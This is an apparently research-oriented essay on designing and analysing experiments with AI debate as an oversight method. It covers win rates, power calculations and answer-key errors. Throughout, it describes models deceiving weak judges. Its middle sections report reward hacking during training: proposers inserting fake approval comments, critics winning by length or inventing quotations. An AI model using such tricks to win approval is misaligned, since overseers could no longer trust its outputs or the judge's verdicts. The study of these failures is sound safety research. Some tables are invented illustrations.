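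Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder. Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models argued and which sides they took. If models from different companies share many moral views, a model arguing for its own view would often be arguing for the judge's view too. Comparing two models with opposite views as they defend the same side would separate these explanations.

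### The agent score difference

Honest win rates apply only to debates, which have two sides. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that also works for consultancy and other protocols. It compares how much an agent earns by telling the truth with how much it earns by lying:

agent score difference = log(*p*_true) − log(*p*_false)

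Here *p*_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after the agent argues for it, and *p*_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the agent argues for that instead. The experimenter runs the protocol twice per question, once for each answer. If the payments reviewer believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29, with natural logarithms. A positive score means the agent is more convincing when it argues for the correct answer.

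The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions. A judge who believes everything gives each answer a probability of 1 when the agent argues for it, so the score is zero. If the agent is mostly honest, the judge's accuracy would not reveal this gullibility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time when Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on a sample of school mathematics problems.

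In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a Brier score, because the logarithm becomes infinite if a probability is zero. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × (*p*_true − *p*_false), which ranges from −2 to 2. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the average is twice Youden's J.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were three stronger models, two of them tested both with and without a calculator.

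| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to be honest, but it did only slightly better than the judge alone. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the scores correspond to the judge giving the correct answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% alone. Consultancy did far worse than either. Consultancy differs from reading a single argument mainly because the judge can ask questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this exchange made their judge easier to manipulate.

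They call the experiment a small demonstration and recommend using more questions and more judges. The experiment also relies on prompts to make the model lie, so the compliance problem affects this measure too. A model that lies badly lowers *p*_false and makes every protocol look better at rewarding honesty.

An average can also hide the questions on which a debater gains by lying. Suppose the score is 1.5 on 95 questions and −1.5 on the other 5. The average is 1.35, close to the debate scores in the table, but a model that can recognise those 5 questions will gain by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases for this reason. An experimenter should at least report the share of questions with a negative score, after repeating the sessions to rule out chance.

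Experiments need to vary the dishonest strategy as well as the questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Earlier prover–estimator debate guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may differ between strategies. To test for dominance, an experimenter would keep one honest debater fixed, set it against several kinds of dishonest debater, and report its lowest win rate as well as its average.

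### A strong liar against a weak honest model

Debates between copies of the same model leave out an important case for supervision, where the deceptive model is much more capable than any model the supervisor trusts. Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes tested this case in a short project. They told a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters to write programs containing a hidden flaw. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters argued that each program was malicious, the large model defended it, and another copy of the small model judged. As a baseline, the small model inspected the programs without a debate.

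Only 73 of the 300 programs ran, and 34 of those contained a hidden flaw. The judge flagged 41% of the flawed programs after a debate, while the small model alone flagged 71%. Kraak and colleagues conclude that communication can enable deception, and say that debate may reward persuasiveness over truth when the stronger model is the dishonest one.

Their figures for sound programs change the picture:

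| | Flawed programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 24 of 34 (71%) | 28 of 39 (72%) | −1 point |
| Debate | 14 of 34 (41%) | 14 of 39 (36%) | +5 points |

The small model alone flagged flawed and sound programs at almost the same rate, so it could not tell them apart. Debate made the judge flag both kinds less often. The experiment used too few programs to show whether debate made the judge better or worse at distinguishing them. The lower detection rate would still matter to a company that needed to catch every flaw, but that company could catch them all by flagging every program.

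The data also give a rough estimate of the honest side's win rate. If the small model alleged a flaw in every debate, as the description implies, it was the honest side only when the program was flawed. The honest side therefore won 41% of debates when it was the weaker model and 64% when it was the stronger. Averaging the two on the log-odds scale gives a win rate of about 53% at equal skill, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 64%. This interval includes 50%, so arguing for the truth may have given no advantage in this setting.

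The difference between 41% and 64% cannot be attributed to skill alone, because the large model always argued that the program was safe, and a judge who leaned towards "safe" would produce the same pattern. Having the large model make the accusation in half the debates would separate the effect of skill from that of the judge's bias. Kraak and colleagues also suggest testing models of equal or similar size and letting them run the code, since their debaters could only argue in words.

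*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of capability on a larger scale, though without a judge. Three models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. The researchers told one of the three to defend a plausible wrong answer. The other two abandoned correct answers more often than in a panel with no misleading member, by 0.4 percentage points across three pairings in which the misleading model was less capable than they were, and by 10.2 points across six pairings in which it was more capable. The panels were cooperating, so this is only an analogy for debate, but it suggests that results with equally capable debaters will underestimate what a stronger liar can do.

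### The skill lead at which honesty stops winning

If the honest debater loses to a much more skilled dishonest one, the experimenter learns only that the skill advantage was too large. She can learn more by varying the advantage and estimating where the honest debater's win rate falls to 50%. This parity point measures how large a skill advantage the protocol can tolerate.

To find it, she first rates the debaters on a separate set of questions, where each debater argues the true and false sides equally often. She then pairs them so that the liar's lead ranges from zero to several hundred points, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The table shows invented results for the payments company, with 200 debates at each lead for each type of fault.

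| Type of fault | Equal skill | Liar leads by 100 | By 200 | By 300 | Parity point (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one function | 67% | 53% | 39% | 26% | 120 (94 to 146) |
| Two functions interacting | 51% | 37% | 25% | 16% | 10 (−30 to 50) |
| Long chain of conditions | 39% | 26% | 17% | 10% | −80 (−142 to −18) |

The middle columns give the honest side's win rate. The parity points show that debate is more useful for some types of fault than for others. The company would have missed this if it had tested only a 200-point lead, because the honest side would have lost most debates about all three types. For faults within one function, the advantage of arguing for the truth offsets a lead of about 120 points, so debate can work if the company has an honest debater nearly as skilled as the liar.

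For interacting functions, the honest debater wins about half the time at equal skill, though either side may have a small advantage. For long chains of conditions, the parity point is below zero, so the honest debater must be more skilled than the dishonest one to win half the time. Lying is easier than refuting a lie on that type of fault, so the company should look for another protocol or a better way to split the question.

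The last estimate lies outside the range of leads the company tested, so checking it requires debates in which the honest side has the advantage. The intervals were calculated as if every debate were independent, and they should be wider if the same programs appear many times. Khan and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gives skilled debaters a larger advantage, so the parity point may move as both sides improve. Repeating the measurement with a weaker and a stronger set of debaters would show whether it does.

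### Failures that win rates miss

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. There are usually many honest ways to win a debate, so a debater can select, frame and order true points to serve a purpose unrelated to the question.

In one example from Holland and colleagues, two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is could choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was to blame, which nobody asked the judge to decide. Holland and colleagues prove, for a formal model of debate, that choices too small to affect who wins can convey substantial information over many rounds. Checking for a consistent slant across several rounds limits the strategy they study, but makes more work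 for the judge. They did not test language models, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

An experimenter can look for such effects by asking judges about something outside the debate. The payments company might give one debater a hidden preference for a certain software supplier, and ask reviewers before and after each debate how reliable they think that supplier is. A second group would read debates about the same programs by a debater with no such preference. If the first group's opinion of the supplier rises more, the debates have influenced the reviewers in ways their verdicts on the programs would not reveal.

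## Varying how hard debaters are optimised against the judge

Most debaters in experiments so far were not trained to win debates. Elasky and colleagues, for example, used models as their developers had released them. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training might teach a critic to find faults it now misses or to fool the judge with tricks. A null result with untrained debaters is compatible with either outcome, so it does not show whether debate works as a training method.

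Training also changes the measure of success. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic together, but at deployment they would use only the proposer's first answer, so success depends on how often that answer is right. The judge can make many mistakes and still reward the model for improving. Suppose the payments company's reviewer approves 70% of sound programs and 50% of faulty ones. Sound programs still earn more approval on average, so training on her verdicts pushes the model towards writing them. Training would instead push the model towards faulty programs if it found a kind that she approves more than 70% of the time.

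A model hacks the judge when it wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. How soon this happens depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the experimenter has selected or trained the model to win approval. The experimenter should therefore measure accuracy and judge error at several levels of pressure. The table gives invented results for two training runs at the payments company. In one run the reviewer reads only the program, and in the other she also reads a critique.

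| Training steps | No critic: approved | No critic: sound | With critic: approved | With critic: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 74% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| 300 | 90% | 54% | 70% | 63% |
| 600 | 97% | 42% | 72% | 64% |

An experimenter who stopped at step 0 would report no difference. At step 100 she would report that debate was 5 points worse, and at step 600, 22 points better. Without a critic, approval keeps rising after the share of sound programs starts to fall, which is the usual sign of judge hacking.

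### Best-of-N, preference training and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N selection is the mildest way to apply pressure. The model writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, so selection can find only tricks that the model already produces. If a trick appears in one answer in 1,000, a set of 10 answers contains it about 1% of the time, even if the judge always falls for it.

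In preference training, the model writes two versions of a speech, the judge scores both, and training updates the model to make the higher-scoring version more likely. Because the model itself changes, a trick that wins on one question can spread to others. Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of writing, scoring and adjusting for hundreds of steps or more. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so a trick that was rare at first can become common.

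The amount of optimisation pressure also depends on N, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model. Two experiments that both ran for 300 steps may have applied very different amounts of pressure. The judge's approval is a better common scale because it measures how much progress the model has made on what it was optimised for. Plotting accuracy against approval shows how much accuracy each protocol loses or gains at the same level of approval.

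*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how bad the result of optimising against a judge can be when there is no opponent. A small Qwen3 model was trained on school mathematics problems using the preferences of a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's false positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, but it accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, so only the wrong answers had become more convincing.

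A control in the same experiment used the same algorithm and data but rewarded matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge became no more lenient, so the judge's reward, rather than training in general, had caused the inflation.

Using a different judge for the final measurement would not have revealed the full problem. After the first round of training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that at least one of them had not accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Detecting judge hacking requires ground truth, because a second judge may have the same weakness as the first.

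### Early tests of debate under pressure

A 2023 attempt to train debaters found no significant gain in judge accuracy, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported one in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They gave a small Llama model two rounds of preference training on debates against itself. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate. When they trained consultants instead, the judge sided with the consultants more often but became no more accurate.

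After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, which suggests they had learned more than the first judge's quirks. But debate scored only 2 points above double consultancy, which has no rebuttals. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by discouraging bad habits during training, since its rebuttals made little difference to the verdicts.

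An experiment with images points the same way. Its designers rebuilt the 2018 game in which the judge is a weak classifier that sees only part of a picture. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of them.

The designers varied how hard the agents optimised against the judge by quantilising them. A quantiliser ranks its options and picks at random from the top *k*. It always makes the best move if *k* is 1, and picks cells at random if *k* covers every option. The designers first used a fixed judge trained only on random cells, and measured how often the agent named the image correctly.

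Across six sets of images, the consultant was 3.1 to 22.8 points less accurate at full strength than at zero strength, because it had learned which cells made the judge believe a false answer. The change in debate's accuracy ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. A test at full strength alone would have shown debate leading by 4.8 to 22.9 points, but not that nearly all of this lead came from the consultant's drop in accuracy.

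The zero-strength agent gives the answer that the judge finds most likely on average across all possible sets of four cells. Debate between equally strong debaters never beat this baseline by more than 2.9 points. When the judge was instead trained on the cells that the agents chose, debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the six versions of debate reached 88.3% to 94.1%. The opponent had protected the naive judge from exploitation, but a judge trained on the agents' choices hardly needed that protection.

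This result may not carry over to harder tasks, because random lines of a payments program would seldom reveal a fault, whereas random pieces of a handwritten digit are informative. The two controls are still worth copying. Averaging the judge's verdicts over several looks at the evidence tests whether debate does more than make those verdicts less noisy, and training the judge tests whether debate does more than make up for the judge's inexperience.

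### Extra rounds and better critics

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used best-of-N selection as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at about $500 per question. A weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that the solution was right.

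With this pool, the researchers could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. If *r* is a solution's rank in a pool of *K*, with *r* = *K* for the one that scores highest, the probability that best-of-*n* selects it is:

(*r*/*K*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*K*)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 therefore has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers used the same formula for critics but reversed the ranking, since a critic's task is to lower the judge's score. They could then increase the optimisation pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

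Without a critic, more selection lowered the proposer's accuracy on programming problems even as the judge's approval rose, but it raised accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy on the programming problems and formal proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

Each extra round also takes more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gains, the researchers let a proposer without a critic think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

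Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no detectable gain over an ordinary critique on any of the three tasks. Arcadia Alignment rightly treat this as inconclusive, and it does not show that training a critic is pointless. The critic can change the result only by reordering the proposer's solutions, so light selection has little effect. Heavy selection could have a larger effect, but its estimate is noisier because it depends on a few extreme critiques. The ordinary critic may also have left little room for improvement.

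A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques brought a large improvement, while keeping only the most damaging critique brought almost none, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A study that compares one critique with the most damaging of ten should also include the average over all ten. Otherwise, it may credit the contest between debaters with a gain that came from steadier scores.

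One of the published transcripts shows why a critic's success with the judge is not the same as skill. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. Both critiques examined a small case in which a walker starts at a centre joined to two outer points, where the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, called the match an accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A strong critique calculated 4, called this a decisive counterexample, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

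Arcadia Alignment present the second critique as a successful calculation, but the correct value is 5. The first move always reaches an outer point. After that, each attempt to reach the other outer point takes two moves and works half the time, which adds 4 moves on average. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but selection had rewarded a critique that confidently stated a false number. An experimenter who scored only verdicts would have taken this as evidence of a better critic.

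Best-of-N selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question. Learning such a trick is one of the main dangers of reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so the experiment resembles a developer using last year's model to supervise this year's.

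The experiment compared three rewards. In the baseline, the reward came from a judge that read only the proposer's solution. In debate, the judge also read a critique, which the same model wrote in its role as critic. In the third condition, the reward came from the answer key, to show roughly how much the model could improve if the judge never erred. The first two conditions used the key only for measurement.

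| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate raised the peak by about 2 points. To put this in proportion, Kenton and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the baseline and the answer key it had closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

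This percentage is much less certain than it looks from the formula. If debate's true peak were at its lower bound and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have closed only 23% of the gap. The bounds are also too narrow, because the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent. In addition, the upper reference comes from a single run.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. An experimenter should report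 accuracy at a final step chosen in advance as well as at the peak.

In the baseline transcripts, the proposer began to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, as though someone had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also declared that problems were flawed and relied on an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

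The debate proposer might have hacked the judge less simply because its policy had changed less by the same training step. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the proposer to solve problems. The higher peak counts against this as the whole explanation, but a baseline run with the same learning rate and the same amount of proposer training would settle the question. Plotting accuracy against approval would also help, because a run that was merely slower would follow the same curve as the baseline.

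Kenton and colleagues checked whether the debaters had stopped learning by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. A stable win rate would not have shown this, because it also stays stable when both players improve equally fast. The proposer made clear progress for about 40% of training and the critic for about 25%, after which neither improved consistently. This fits the point at which accuracy levelled off, and makes it less likely that debate looked stable only because the researchers stopped training too soon.

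The amount of training data also affects how strongly debaters are optimised against the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, reward on the training problems rose faster. Performance on new problems suffered badly when the reward came from the answer key, but much less when it came from the judge. They attribute this to the judge making similar errors on every problem, so that a trick for fooling it carries over to new problems more easily than a mathematical skill does.

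### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps more when the judge is weaker by removing the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline proposer hacked this weaker judge faster. Debate slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it more. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that weaker judges were hacked faster, within one family of models.

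In preliminary runs, the rebuttal did not help the full-strength judge, because debate had already kept that judge's error stable. An experimenter who tested only that judge would have recorded a null result for the extra round and might have dropped it. The debates that helped the weak judge were still poor. The critic invented quotations, and the proposer answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

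Letting the judge reason more can change how scores develop as optimisation continues. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges without reasoning hacked them severely. Models trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a much stronger judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A test that ended at step 500 would have missed most of that improvement. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* attributes part of the success to adversarial outputs, so the stronger judge was not a reliable substitute for an answer key.

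Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both with and without a critic, evidently because solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending a deliberate mistake.

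When the critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed. The reward corrected only the proposer, because the critic earns nothing for being honest.

Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a mild test because training can easily override an instruction, while a model that had learned to deceive over a long period might keep doing so. For the same reason, they recommend starting debate training before models are misaligned. Two models that already wanted to fool the judge could cooperate to do it, and the protocol works only if each tries to beat the other.

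### The critic that won by length

The critic also hacked the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge wrongly rated long critiques as good, and Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They solved this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, which they stated in the instructions and enforced with a penalty that grew with each extra word.

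All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with debate will probably lead to a hacked judge unless the experimenter restricts the players.

They then tested whether the critic could have done better. They froze the proposer and rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly and another for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The first critic learned well, but the second learned slowly. The model could therefore tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble persuading the judge, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge seldom changed its decision. An experimenter with a null result can use this comparison to tell whether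 the critic lacked knowledge or the judge could not use it.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a proposer and critic in much the same way and saw the judge get worse. With a weaker judge, debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with two critic turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and denounce it in its second.

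| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's starting accuracy | Slightly below the judge's 67% | Close to the ceiling before the researchers restricted its reasoning |
| Problems | Private set, similar to a US competition for strong school students | Harder part of MATH, a public set |
| Limit on reasoning | Not shortened | 768 tokens, about 575 words |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
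| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Debate runs in the main comparison | Four | One for each protocol and judge |
| Judge error during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more right answers |

Several explanations fit this difference. Kenton and colleagues emphasise starting accuracy. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team artificially shortened the model's reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the starting accuracy.

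Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic speaks last and gains from every rejection, whether or not its critique is honest. These rules cannot be enough on their own, because Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had them too. They may still be necessary, and an experiment that penalised spurious critiques or let both sides finish at the same time would test that.

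Only one explanation, the limit on the critic's length, has been tested directly. Kenton and colleagues ran their game with and without a limit and saw the difference, though only in preliminary runs. The judge's strength also has some support as an explanation. Wells and colleagues saw the problem develop more slowly in a single run with their stronger judge, and Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge deteriorated faster than their full-strength one. None of these results shows that a 100-word limit would have protected Wells and colleagues' judge.

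The two teams also saw different effects on the proposer. A critic that fooled the judge destroyed the proposer's accuracy in one case, but in the other it kept rising. One possible reason is that this kind of training compares the rewards for several answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still get four times as much reward on average, so the proposer can learn from the difference. If the critic wins every time, all answers get the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This would fit both outcomes, but nobody has tested it.

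A small experiment could narrow the explanations by testing two of them together. The experimenter would train on two sets of problems, one that the model has nearly mastered and one where it has plenty of room to improve, each with and without a 100-word limit on the critic. If the limit prevents hacking on both sets, starting accuracy probably matters little. If it works only on the harder set, both explanations are partly right.

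Whether Wells and colleagues' result counts as a failure depends on the intended use. A developer who will discard the critic may accept a harsh one as long as the proposer keeps improving. But a judge that has learned to reject most sound programs is useless to the payments company if it wants to keep using debates to check finished programs.

### Logging judge error and keeping failed runs

The proposer's accuracy kept rising in Wells and colleagues' runs even as the judge got worse, so tracking that accuracy alone would have missed the judge's decline. Experimenters therefore need to record the judge's false positive and false negative rates at every checkpoint. A critic that hacks the judge raises the false negative rate, while a proposer that does so raises the false positive rate.

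*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a workable routine. Every 10 steps, the model answers each of 100 held-out problems twice, and the researchers count the wrong answers that use a particular trick and win the judge's approval. They subtract the rate at step 0 so that mistakes the judge was already making don't count as hacking. The payments company could do the same with a fixed set of programs with planted faults, and also log the critic's win rate and the length of each speech. A rising win rate together with longer speeches would have revealed the critic's habit to Kenton and colleagues within a few checkpoints.

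The same experiment shows why a flat curve can mislead. As a positive control, the researchers built a judge with a deliberate loophole. A model seeded with the relevant behaviour was exploiting the loophole by step 150. An unseeded model produced that behaviour only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole, although the judge was just as easy to fool in both runs. If a protocol appears to resist hacking, the experimenter should check how often the model tried the exploit before attributing the resistance to the protocol.

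Failed runs are equally informative. Kenton and colleagues describe several variants that did not work:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Critic with no word limit | Critic won almost every round and accuracy collapsed |
| Critic that did not train alongside the proposer | Similar to the baseline or worse |
| Debates that could end in a draw | Similar to the baseline or worse |
| No critic, judge picks the better of two solutions | Hacked faster than the baseline |
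| No critic, solution in short numbered steps | Lower peak, then a faster decline |

The evidence supports only the claim that debate protected this judge when the critic had to be brief. A reader who didn't see the first row would conclude more broadly that debate protects the judge.

The second row seems to conflict with work by Arcadia Alignment, in which an ordinary critic did as well as an optimised one. The difference in how hard the proposers were optimised could explain this. A proposer that picks the best of 10 answers has little opportunity to learn a fixed critic's blind spots, but one that trains for many steps can exploit them. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and Kenton and colleagues' runs with fixed critics were preliminary. To find out whether a fixed critic starts to fail as optimisation increases, an experiment could train one proposer against a fixed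 critic and another against a critic that learns, and compare them at each level of approval.

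## Sample sizes, pre-specified readings and a complete example design

A large enough test can show that any gain from debate over consultancy is too small to matter, though no test can show that the two are exactly equal. The experimenter has to decide on the smallest gain that would matter before she collects data. *Making 'null effects' informative* calls this threshold the smallest effect size of interest and gives an example from medicine. Patients rate their back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, and 9 millimetres is the smallest change that they describe as feeling slightly better.

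The payments company could base its threshold on costs. If debate costs $40 more per program than consultancy, and a wrong verdict costs $800 on average, debate pays for itself only if it prevents at least 5 wrong verdicts per 100 programs.

### Ruling out a 5-point gain

Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time under the baseline, and the company compares two separate groups of judgements. It accepts a 5% risk of ruling out a 5-point gain that really exists. If debate makes no difference, it wants an 80% chance of ruling that gain out. This 80% is the test's power. Each group then needs

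n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,040 judgements

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 1,040 judgements in each group, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points. The company can rule out a 5-point gain if debate's observed lead is below 5 − (1.645 × 2.0) = 1.7 points. The lead will be that small 80% of the time if debate makes no difference, and 5% of the time if it adds 5 points.

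With 100 judgements in each group, debate would have to score 5.7 points below consultancy before the company could rule out a 5-point gain. Even if the two protocols were equally good, that would happen only about one time in five.

This test does not show whether debate does harm. To show that the difference is less than 5 points in either direction, the company needs an equivalence test, which combines a test against a 5-point gain with a test against a 5-point loss. For the same power, it takes about 1,440 judgements per group. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting both limits in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. The usual alternative is to report a non-significant difference as "no effect", which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes as one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

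Elasky and colleagues calculated that they could reliably have detected gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1 in their two null pairings, and concluded only that debate produced no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points.

### How pairing and repetition change the sample size

The company can save judgements by using the same programs under both protocols. Some programs are hard to judge whatever the protocol, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. The number of programs it needs is then

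n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / 0.05²

where D is the share of programs that the judge gets right under one protocol and wrong under the other. If verdicts under the two protocols were unrelated, D would be 42% and the formula would give 1,040 again. In the experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts. With D at 21%, the company needs about 520 programs, or 1,040 judgements in total instead of 2,080. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction, because scores on shared questions are usually correlated.

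If 52 reviewers each judge 20 programs under one protocol, their 1,040 verdicts carry less information than verdicts from 1,040 different people, because one reviewer's leniency affects all 20 of their verdicts. The required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of verdicts per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 1,040 to about 2,030 verdicts per group. Having every reviewer work under both protocols removes much of this increase, since a generally lenient reviewer then affects both scores.

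Questions can form clusters too. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. An experimenter who overlooked this would need nine times as many questions to reach the precision she thought she had.

Asking a model judge about the same program several times reduces only the noise in the judge's own answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6, and any further improvement requires new questions.

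A power calculation accounts only for chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) avoids calling one of its null results "powered" because the simulation behind its power figure let the supposed cause act directly on the outcome. The figure therefore did not show that the experiment could detect a change in behaviour. A debate experiment therefore needs a positive control as well as a large sample.

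### Errors in the answer key

A large sample cannot correct a faulty answer key. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 Python programming tasks in BigCodeBench had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Repairing these tasks raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, at least four times the gain the payments company is looking for.

One task calls for a series of values between two dates, inclusive of both. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, which counted as two false positives under the answer key. Another test required three files with identical names in one folder, which no file system allows.

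Random errors in the answer key shrink every measured difference. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a judge who is right 70% of the time scores (0.9 × 70%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 66%, and a true gain of 5 points looks like 4. Ruling out that gain then takes about 1,730 judgements per group instead of 1,040.

Errors in the answer key can reverse the result if the protocol changes how often the judge agrees with them. Suppose 10% of the company's programs are correct but fail a broken test, so the key marks them as wrong. The judge accepts half of these programs after a consultancy and 90% after a debate in which someone explains why the program is correct. Debate then raises the judge's true accuracy on the full set by 4 points, but accuracy measured against the key falls by 4 points.

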